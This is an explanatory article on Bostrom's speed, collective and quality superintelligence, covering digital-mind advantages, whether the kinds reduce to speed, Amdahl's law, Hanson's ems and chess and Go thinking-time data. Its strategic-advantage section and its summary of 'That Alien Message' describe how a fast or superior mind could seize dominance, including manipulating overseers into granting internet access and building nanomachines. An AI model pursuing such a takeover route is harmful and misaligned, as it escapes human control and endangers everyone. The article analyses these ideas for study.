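# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence as distinct sources of power

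## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields of thought. Calculators and chess programs do not qualify, because they outperform people only at narrow tasks. A superintelligence could in principle arise from enhanced brains or better organisations, but most of the literature concerns artificial intelligence (AI), which has far more room to grow.

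The philosopher Nick Bostrom set much of the subject's vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an earlier short essay of the same title, Bostrom (2009) described human brain power as arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, more brain power would change a great deal, and there are several ways to get it. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom calls the corresponding kinds of mind speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

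### Bostrom's definitions

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom has in mind a difference of several orders of magnitude. A mind that did a century of thinking in a month would qualify, since it would run 1,200 times as fast as a human one. His example is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description: at ten thousand times human speed, the emulation reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (a million times eight hours is a little over 900 years of thought without sleep). The emulation has ideas sooner than the person whose brain it reproduces, but its ideas are no better.

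The outside world would seem slow to a fast mind. In Bostrom's example, a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours (a one-metre drop would seem to last about 75 minutes). He expects such a mind to prefer digital work to physical work, and to prefer dealing with other fast minds rather than people. Long-distance communication would also seem slower. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind a million times faster than ours, a signal to the far side of the globe would seem to take as long as the flight does for a human passenger. Members of a fast team might therefore choose to run on computers in the same building.

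A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Those current systems include firms, academic fields and humanity as a whole, as they stood in the early twenty-first century. A million researchers would not qualify by number alone, since the world already has several million, but they might if they divided up every problem well, shared each result at once and never worked at cross purposes. Bostrom says that neither a world population 50% larger nor a better format for conferences would be enough.

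His loosely organised example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* doubted that progress would follow. The reader noted that Europe had Newton when its population was under 200 million in 1700, while today's much larger population has not produced geniuses in proportion. By the reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another reader answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Neither had data that could distinguish the two explanations, but under either one, a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times the progress.

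Bostrom also distinguishes collective intelligence from wisdom. An organisation could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business superbly, yet neglect the precautions that would keep it from destroying itself.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture, because nobody has met a mind well above the top of the human range. Bostrom defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Quality superintelligence*, a glossary entry by Pablo and Leo, uses a typical human mind as the standard, so the speed requirement is modest. Bostrom explains the quality requirement by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have at least as much raw computing power in their brains as people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of them comes near human planning or abstract thought.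 Computing power and numbers do not account for the human lead, so much of it must come from the way human brains are built. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

His other illustration is people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune though their minds are normal in most other respects. Ordinary talents therefore depend on specialised circuitry, and there may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry. A mind with one of these talents would see things that no team of people would see, however large. Bostrom finds a smaller gap of this kind among humans. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and an office building full of literary hacks could hardly have produced its equal.

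The three kinds are not sharply separated. Bostrom allows that a collective could become a single mind of higher quality if its members were integrated closely enough. It is disputed whether the three are distinct at all.

### Why digital minds could gain on all three

Bostrom gives ten reasons to expect machines to surpass brains, five based on hardware and five on software. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists all ten on its page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

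Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors Bostrom compares them with run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything a brain does in under a second must therefore take about a hundred successive steps or fewer, and the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. Many useful algorithms can't be divided up that way. But component speed alone doesn't determine how fast a mind thinks, since a mind made of fast parts may need a great many cycles for each thought. Bostrom also judged in 2014 that the brain's total processing power still compared well with that of computers.

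Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light, which can carry messages between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second. Signal speed limits how large a system can be as well as how fast it can work. Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. A nerve impulse covers 60 centimetres in the five milliseconds available each way, so the largest possible brain is a ball of about 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, Bostrom's figure is 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, a ball about a thousand kilometres across, or the size of a dwarf planet.

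The skull limits the size of a human brain much more tightly than that. A brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and must fit inside a head and run on what a body can supply, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and use other computers elsewhere. People can also hold only four or five items in mind at once, and one estimate puts an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, well below the capacity of a cheap smartphone. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp directly what people can only work out step by step. That would be a gain in quality as well as speed. Microprocessors also do not tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades, as brains do.

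The software advantages have more to do with the number of minds. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly, skills included, while humans are born helpless and without their parents' knowledge. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and expects it to avoid the conflicting goals that slow down human organisations. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases from time to time, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. They would need to store knowledge in a shared format, which the first brain emulations would not do.

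Software could also raise quality in two ways. First, programmers can edit it. They could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain and observe the effect, which is far harder to do with a living brain. Second, designers could build in new abilities. Seeing feels effortless to people only because they have dedicated machinery for it. A machine with equally specialised support for engineering or business strategy would have a large advantage over minds that must rely on general-purpose thought for those subjects.

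### Models, copies and compute

Bostrom's scheme predates current AI systems, so applying it to them requires a few more terms. A model is the large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and that turns an input into an output. A copy is one running instance of a model; many copies can run at once from the same weights. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Language models normally produce tokens in order, each depending on the ones before, so a long chain of reasoning takes time even when more computers are available. An agent is a copy that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

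Training compute is the computation developers use to make a model, and inference compute is the computation anyone uses to run it afterwards. Training compute goes into the weights that all copies of the model share, while inference compute can go into longer reasoning by one copy or into running more copies. The same billion dollars of hardware can therefore provide different kinds of advantage.

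*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a newer list of six ways digital minds differ from biological ones. It includes only advantages that grow with compute. Most of the six have a counterpart in Bostrom's ten, and each can be loosely matched to the form of superintelligence it serves.

| Advantage that grows with compute | Closest entry in Bostrom's list | Form it mainly serves |
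|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed: present models take in several books in seconds | None of its own, though he mentions adding sensors | Speed |
| Internal processing speed, from faster successive steps or more parallel ones | Speed of components | Speed; collective where the work is parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | Storage capacity | Quality |
| Substrate independence: moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | None of its own | Any, depending on the new hardware |
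| Lossless replication, of memories as well as code | Duplicability | Collective |
| Sharing of experience at high bandwidth | Memory sharing | Collective |

Only memory directly affects quality. Editable code and new mental machinery, the entries in Bostrom's list that improve quality most, have no row here because extra hardware does not by itself produce better code. Genewein and colleagues treat better code separately, as a product of research, some of which AI systems may do. They also say that running more instances of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, though the instances could staff very large organisations of digital workers.

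Neil Lawrence reportedly doubts that faster input is an advantage for machines. He argues that people form deep abstractions because they can exchange so little information with the world, and that machines able to exchange far more may not need such abstractions and so may never acquire them. However, training on human writing seems to give machines at least some human abstractions.

Under the same report's standard, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of their time or less. One ASI might consist of millions of instances. A system could meet this standard through almost any mixture of speed, numbers and quality, so the standard can be used to judge whether a system is an ASI, but it doesn't specify which mixture made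 it one.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom defines the direct reach of a form of superintelligence as what it can do with the abilities it already has. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building the other forms. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach because each could eventually invent the technology for the others. A very fast researcher, for example, could spend subjective centuries designing a better mind. He says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach too, provided people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. The indirect reaches may not be equal in practice, when time and resources are limited.

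The three forms differ in direct reach, and Bostrom doubts that they have a fixed ranking, since an enormously fast mind might outdo one that was only slightly higher in quality. Other things being equal, speed superintelligence does best at tasks that require many sequential steps. Collective superintelligence does best at tasks that can be divided into parts for different members to solve and check independently, and at tasks that need many kinds of expertise; Bostrom gives the example of building a space shuttle.

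Bostrom ranks quality highest, "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that neither speed nor numbers could solve in practice. Such problems would have many interlocking parts, so that no partial solution can be checked by itself, and progress on them may require concepts that people cannot find or cannot use. Some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs might be examples, but Bostrom offers no proven case. His argument extends the gap between Proust and hack writers beyond the human range, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks that enough hacks with enough time would have matched Proust.

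### Why the distinction matters

A strategic domain is a field in which success brings power over others, such as cyber operations, war, weapons research, diplomacy or politics. A decisive strategic advantage is a position of superiority that would allow its holder to dominate the world. Whether a technology provides one depends on the opposition. According to the glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, one that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

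*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for an AI to gain such a position, since groups of people have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as the earlier notes, Bostrom similarly held that a set of skills strong in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But he was describing a patient, internally united power without opponents, and most of the difficulty in a strategic domain comes from opponents.

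It matters which advantage a system has over its opponents, because each has different limits. A fast mind still has to wait for the physical world, which Genewein and colleagues count among the basic limits on any ASI. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. A collective needs a task that can be divided, and communication between its members adds overhead. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Better reasoning can avoid wasted experiments and find shorter routes, but it cannot supply an observation that nobody has made, and some problems cannot be solved by any computation.

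Rivals can also respond to each form in different ways. A rival with a comparable model can respond to a larger number of copies by buying or renting more computers. It can respond to greater speed by looking for faster hardware, or by moving the contest to areas where the pace depends on factories and armies. If Bostrom is right about direct reach, neither more computers nor faster hardware is sure to help against better reasoning, and the rival needs a better model of its own.

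The three forms of superintelligence don't have to arrive together. A capable model can be copied as soon as it exists, up to the limits of the available hardware. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware would allow, would amount to superintelligence even if each had only human-level ability. Quality superintelligence could also come first, if a model reasons better than any person but costs so much to run that its owner can at first afford only a few slow copies.

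## Are the three kinds really distinct?

Bostrom treats speed, collective and quality superintelligence as distinct, but there are serious arguments that the other two reduce to speed. One is that better reasoning may only be faster reasoning. Another is that a fast enough mind may be able to do whatever a group can, which would make the size of the group only a substitute for speed. Both arguments are strong when time is unlimited but much weaker when it is limited.

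### Is better reasoning only faster reasoning?

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do a universal machine's work by hand, one rule at a time. Any AI that runs on a computer is a program, so a sufficiently patient person could work out everything it would output. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter responding to one of Bostrom's endnotes concludes from this that a quality superintelligence is "just radically faster than a human", and asks how it differs from a speed superintelligence.

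David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, makes a more ambitious version of the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If our brains lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and he regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he extends the argument to specialised brain circuitry, such as the kind that people with amusia lack. A brain region for mathematical insight exchanges electrical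 and chemical signals with its neighbours, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it.

This argument is about what people could become. Someone who needs an added device to have an insight does not have the insight yet, so the argument concerns indirect reach and does not address differences in direct reach. Deutsch also emphasizes software. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, people differ from apes mainly in their program rather than its speed, and a difference in program is close to what Bostrom means by a difference in quality.

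The usual reply to the pencil-and-paper argument is that following a program is different from understanding it. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and learns nothing about what he is saying. A participant in the Deutsch thread says that, as a kindergartner, they could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any operation a computer performs. But they would have had no idea what the operations were for, and could not have worked one out again after forgetting it.

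This reply doesn't settle much about power by itself, because a general with a winning plan can win without understanding it. But it does show that the reasoning happens in the program on the paper, which is the better mind, while the person with the pencil acts as its very slow processor. The combination does not meet Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence, which requires at least human speed.

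It would miss that requirement by a wide margin. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. At one operation per second, a person would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and about 800,000 years to produce a hundred-word answer. People also make mistakes. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* thought people too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine at all, and another answered that a person who gets one step in twenty wrong could use a method that tolerates errors. If the mistakes were independent, doing every step about forty times and taking the majority answer would be enough for the hundred-word reply, so the task would take about forty times as long but would still be possible.

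All of this assumes that the person already has the program. Another reader imagined giving a monkey an impossibly fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them, and the reader expected to do only somewhat better. The person could try every program instead, but in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter calculated how much computing time a general strategy of this kind needs. His agent does at least as well as any program up to a chosen length and time limit, but its computing time is the time limit multiplied by 2<sup>*l*</sup>, where *l* is the length in bits. For programs of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, the multiplier is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

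Vernor Vinge had already doubted that speed was the important thing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and thought that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life, though a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. The example doesn't refute the universality argument, since dogs cannot follow written rules. Deutsch could accept it, because he tentatively believes that humans reached universality in a single jump. But it does illustrate that speed adds little when the necessary kind of thought is missing. Deutsch thinks no possible mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpass dogs', but his claim that people can understand anything explicable goes beyond the mathematics, which concerns only what they can compute.

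Even where speed can replace quality, the amount of speed needed varies. Doubling a computer's speed halves the time for every task, but a better algorithm can change how the time grows with the size of the problem, as when the number of steps for *n* items falls from *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n* log *n*. To match the better algorithm, the old one would need a computer about 50,000 times as fast for a million items and about 33 million times as fast for a billion. Sometimes the substitution is much easier. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that a clinical trial with an inefficient design can match a better one by including more trials.

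Quality may not be a single quantity either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom moves between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most of what human minds do, one measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Under the first meaning, intelligence consists of many skills that need not improve together. The speed needed to make up for weaker reasoning would then differ from skill to skill, so researchers would have to measure it for each one.

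### Can one fast mind do the work of a group?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that a fast mind comparable to a group can do anything the group can, at least as well, because it can do the parts of a task in turn. It therefore doesn't need tasks to be divisible, and it avoids most of the group's communication costs. It is also faster than any member of the group.

Let *W* be the total work in a task, in hours of thought at normal speed, and let *D* be the length, in the same hours, of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. *N* people at normal speed need at least *W*/*N* hours, even if they share the work equally, and at least *D* hours, because nobody can start a step in the chain until someone has finished the previous one. A mind running *N* times as fast needs only *W*/*N* hours, so it never finishes later than the group, and it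 finishes earlier whenever *D* is greater than *W*/*N*. For example, if a task contains 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain takes 100 hours, 100 people need at least 100 hours, while a mind running 100 times as fast needs 10.

| *N* | *N* people at normal speed | One mind, *N* times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | At least 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 | At least 100 hours | 10 hours |
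| 1,000 | At least 100 hours | 1 hour |

Ten people might match the fast mind if they divided the work perfectly. An eleventh could not make them any faster.

Real organisations are often slow in this way. In Grace's example, when someone steals chewing gum from a shop owned by the American retailer Target, the company responds no faster than one employee can. Any greater intelligence it has went into procedures and incentives that people worked out beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

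The fast mind has this advantage only if it is as able as the group's members and has enough memory to leave one part of the work and return to it later without losing anything. The argument also applies only to thought. A thousand people can be in a thousand places at once, while a fast mind would need a thousand sets of cameras and hands. The argument also leaves out price. A thousand copies of a model may cost far less than one copy running a thousand times as fast, and hardware that fast may not exist.

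Grace considers one counterexample, that groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches and so can think more productively than one person could. She answers that a single fast mind could also use different approaches at different times.

Her answer works for knowledge that comes from study. If a hundred specialists have each trained for ten years, a mind a hundred times as fast could complete all their courses in the same ten years. The specialists are ahead only if the comparison leaves out their training time. Her answer works less well for knowledge that comes from observing the world. If each specialist spent the ten years observing a different volcano, the fast mind would have needed instruments at all hundred volcanoes, and its speed would not have shortened the ten years.

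A fast mind would find it harder to reproduce a group's differences of approach. A year spent on a wrong idea affects how a person approaches the next one, whereas a colleague who never heard of the wrong idea is free of its influence. A digital mind could avoid this problem because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people can save, halt and restore it with its memories intact. It could return to its state before the wrong idea and start again, or load a chemist's training for one attempt and an engineer's for the next. But it would then be running the members of a group one after another, and it is no longer clear that it would be one mind. The counterexample fails against a fast mind that can do this, though it holds against a single continuous personality with settled habits. A large group isn't necessarily diverse either, since a thousand copies of one model begin with the same knowledge.

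### Is a collective a separate kind at all?

Grace also suggests that collective intelligence is a way to be faster or to do better things, and Bostrom's definitions support her. He defines speed and quality by what a system does better, but he defines a collective partly by what it is made of. A research institute might beat its rivals by finishing first or by finding answers they miss, and knowing that it is an institute doesn't tell us which. A reader of Grace's notes objected that the threshold for collective superintelligence depends on how good present organisations are. Another observed that Wal-Mart and South Korea already have much more general problem-solving power than any living person.

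Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. Their artificial superintelligence may be one instance or millions, and they set the bar for it high so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. They treat humans the same way, counting a group's best result whether it comes from the best individual or from a team of the ideal size. The difference would still matter to a rival looking for a weakness, since a collective may depend on communication links that a single mind doesn't need.

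Their definition takes its inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter presented in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent, in their sense, is anything that takes turns with an environment, receiving an observation and a reward and then choosing an action. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

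The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it does well in only one fairly complicated environment.

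The agent in this formula is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities for actions, to every possible history. One mind, a committee of millions and an enormous table of ready-made answers receive the same score if they follow the same rule. Legg and Hutter accept this even for the table, because they care about how well a system works, not what goes on inside it.

The formula also leaves out how long an agent takes to act. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century over every move can score as well as one that takes a microsecond. A person and an emulation of that person running ten thousand times as fast would score the same if they made the same choices. The emulation might score higher if it used its speed to think more about each move, but only because its choices improved. Legg and Hutter reject including resource limits in the definition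 of intelligence. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The score does reward one kind of speed, learning from little data.

The Legg-Hutter score is therefore an almost pure measure of quality and a poor guide to who would win a race. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is just as impractical. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists AIXI's giant computing resources among several unrealistic assumptions, and notes that Orseau and Ring proposed "space-time-embedded intelligence" as a more realistic framework. Genewein and colleagues use the score only informally, and their own standard for superintelligence includes a time requirement.

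### Differences of principle and differences of cost

*W* and *D* also help distinguish what is left of the three kinds. Adding people divides the total work, *W*, but this saves time only until the longest chain of dependent steps, *D*, becomes the limit. Adding speed reduces the time for both by the same factor. Better reasoning can find a different method with less work or a shorter chain, and no fixed increase in speed would match that benefit on every problem.

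In principle, a sufficiently fast mind can therefore do all of a group's thinking, but a group can't always match a fast mind. A group working at normal speed can't finish a series of dependent steps in less time than the steps take one after another, unless a member thinks of a way to shorten the series. The group's advantages over the fast mind are lower cost and more eyes and hands. Whether a system counts as one mind or many is mostly a matter of description.

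Quality and speed differ only in how much time and computation a problem takes, provided the slower reasoner has the better mind's program and no deadline. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it concerns problems that people cannot solve in practice. Someone without the program has to find or invent it, and running the same mind faster does not guarantee success within any useful time. In a contest with a deadline, needing that much time has the same effect as being unable to solve the problem.

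## What does thinking faster buy?

Thinking faster reduces the time needed to work through a series of steps that each depend on the one before, which running extra copies of a mind cannot do. But most projects also include steps other than thinking, such as growing a cell culture or waiting for a permit, and faster thinking does not shorten these.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job nobody speeds up soon limits the whole. He was writing about computers with several processors, but the rule applies to any kind of acceleration. Let *f* be the share of the original time that goes on the accelerated part, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. The time needed falls from 1 to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so

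overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting. At ten times the speed of thought it takes 46 days, a little over twice as fast. At a thousand times it takes just over 40 days, and no increase in speed can bring it below 40. The first doubling of speed saves 30 days, while going from tenfold to a thousandfold saves less than six. At tenfold speed, halving the wait would cut the project from 46 days to 26, which is more than any further increase in speed could save.

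The 40-day minimum applies only to this plan, though, and a fast researcher may be able to change the plan. At tenfold speed, 40 days of waiting feel like 400, which is enough time to prepare for every likely result or to work out that one of the experiments is unnecessary.

### Emulations at many speeds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out in detail what a society of fast brain emulations, or "ems", might look like. He assumes that people can copy ems cheaply and run them at different speeds, but cannot usefully reorganise them beyond a few small adjustments. His ems therefore have the advantages of speed and numbers with little gain in quality. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth.

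Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same memory, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. If cost is proportional to speed, one kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed and does the same amount of thinking per day.

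Hanson expects the typical working em to be a kilo-em, and managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast em can coordinate more tasks. The rest of the world does not speed up with them. A program that runs for one second keeps a kilo-em waiting for what feels like 17 minutes, so he expects ems to give up most software that cannot run in parallel. Kilo-ems also need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delay. If a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, a kilo-em reacts in a ten-thousandth, which is enough time for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. For ems a thousand times faster still, the distance is 15 metres.

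Hanson's economy doubles every few weeks, yet he says that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth". This is consistent with cost being proportional to speed, since a fixed hardware budget then buys the same total amount of thought at any speed. The economy grows so quickly mainly because factories can make new workers as fast as they make other equipment. But speed can still give some ems an advantage over others. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because the rulers could run faster than their subjects.

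### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a far larger gap in speed. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half and about four million bits. The bits seem to form a picture, and another picture follows every ten years. The second confirms one of the two leading theories, that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space. Physicists have to revise their equations after the third, and by the fifth they can predict what they will see.

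The senders turn out to be rather stupid aliens who are running the human universe as a simulation. The humans study the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access, and have an unsuspecting alien mix the contents of vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are thinking about 60 billion times as fast. Learning the aliens' psychology and gaining internet access takes half an hour of alien time, which gives the humans about 3.5 million years to plan.

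Speed is only one of their advantages. They are also cleverer than the aliens, have a whole civilisation of researchers, and keep to one plan for half a billion years. Yudkowsky also makes the aliens careless and sets the story in a world where a few vials are enough to start an industry. A single ordinary person running 60 billion times as fast would have the time but none of the other advantages, and the story gives little reason to think time alone would be enough.

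### Does thought run out of data?

Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer the common objection that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. If there is, a faster mind reaches the limit sooner and then has to wait for more data like everyone else.

Yudkowsky agrees there is a limit but thinks people come nowhere near it. On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and each picture in the story has four million bits, though many are redundant. The ideal way to use them is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on each bit, but it would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky nevertheless claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would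 have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

A mind can think of a theory without knowing that it is right. For an apple near the ground, general relativity's predictions differ from those of Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, too little for a webcam to show. Yudkowsky allows that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis after three frames. He also says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So if two theories predict the same three frames, more thought about those frames can favour the simpler theory but cannot test whether the other is right.

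The history of general relativity suggests that faster thinking would speed up some parts of science but not others. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and Bernhard Riemann had developed the geometry needed to explain it a few years before. Einstein explained the shift in 1915. A physicist who thought faster might have done so decades sooner. But Einstein's theory also made a new prediction about how far the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers tested it in 1919, but they could do so only during a total eclipse, which faster thinking would not have made happen any sooner.

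The objection is weakest in mathematics, which needs no observations, and in software, where a test may take only seconds. Genewein and colleagues list several examples of such work by AI systems in 2026. They include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Speed was not the only advantage behind these results, but none of them required a physical experiment.

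### Thinking time in chess and Go

Games best measure the value of extra thinking time, because a program can play a copy of itself that has longer to think. The result can be expressed as a difference in Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 200 points above should score about 76%.

In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer chess forum, a tester played the chess engine Komodo 9.3 against a copy of itself that had twice as much time, then repeated the match at longer and longer times. Eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points. The total of 766 points implies that Komodo with 256 times as long would score about 99% against itself.

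Stronger chess engines gain less from extra thinking time. In *time odds matches*, a 2021 test of eleven engines over 35,750 games, going from one second per move to two added 38 rating points for Stockfish 14 and 121 for Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 1,000 points lower. Stockfish drew between 83% and 90% of its games in these tests, and a player that seldom loses has little room to improve its score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) noted that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess compared with Go. In a 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass put the gain from doubling the speed of today's top engines at almost zero, down from about 70 points in the past.

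Draws do not explain all of the decline. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game, and measures the effect of doubling its thinking time in matches of 10,000 games each. The side with more time won every match, but its score fell from about 56% at the shortest times to 52% at the longest, even though only about 15% of games at the longer times were drawn.

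In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Bertil Braun (2026) trained a small chess network from scratch in two and a half days and varied how many searches it made before each move. Each search follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches. The network's rating was 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase in searches added less than a third as many rating points as the increase from 100 to 1,000.

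People also play better chess when they have more time. Kenneth Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, rates the quality of human moves by comparing them with the judgements of chess engines. Standard games allow about 150 minutes for 60 moves. Quality is 240 points lower when players have 25 minutes and 575 points lower when they have five. But *a tiebreak win and the problem of draws* (2018) found no drop for Magnus Carlsen in the rapid games that decided his world championship match that year, though with a margin of error of 190 points. Within a single game, quicker moves tend to be better. Players rated 2,000 to 2,200 performed at 3,235 on moves that took ten seconds or less and at 1,235 on moves that took 10 to 15 minutes, presumably because they spend longest on the hardest positions.

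In Go the gains are much larger. In the ratings given in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a version of the program AlphaZero gained 1,040 points when it went from 800 searches per move to 16,000, or about 240 points per doubling. According to the paper, the ratings of Go programs seem to rise steadily with the logarithm of thinking time, but this is unlikely to hold for people.

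| Player | Points per doubling at shorter times | Points per doubling at longer times |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3, chess | 144 | 51 |
| Fruit 2.1, chess | 121 | 112 |
| Stockfish 14, chess | 38 | 24 |
| Braun's network, chess | 141 (100 to 1,000 searches) | 41 (10,000 to 100,000 searches) |
| People, chess | 144 (5 to 25 minutes) | 93 (25 to 150 minutes) |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | About 45 | About 16 |
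| AlphaZero, Go | About 240 on average (800 to 16,000 searches) | No separate figure |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A participant in *Doubling of time control* later withdrew some general claims about the value of a doubling, because it depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. Even so, the gain per doubling shrinks in every row that has two figures. A thousandfold increase in speed is only about ten doublings. If the gain per doubling stays constant, each equal step in strength takes twice as much thinking as the one before, and if the gain shrinks, each step takes more than twice as much.

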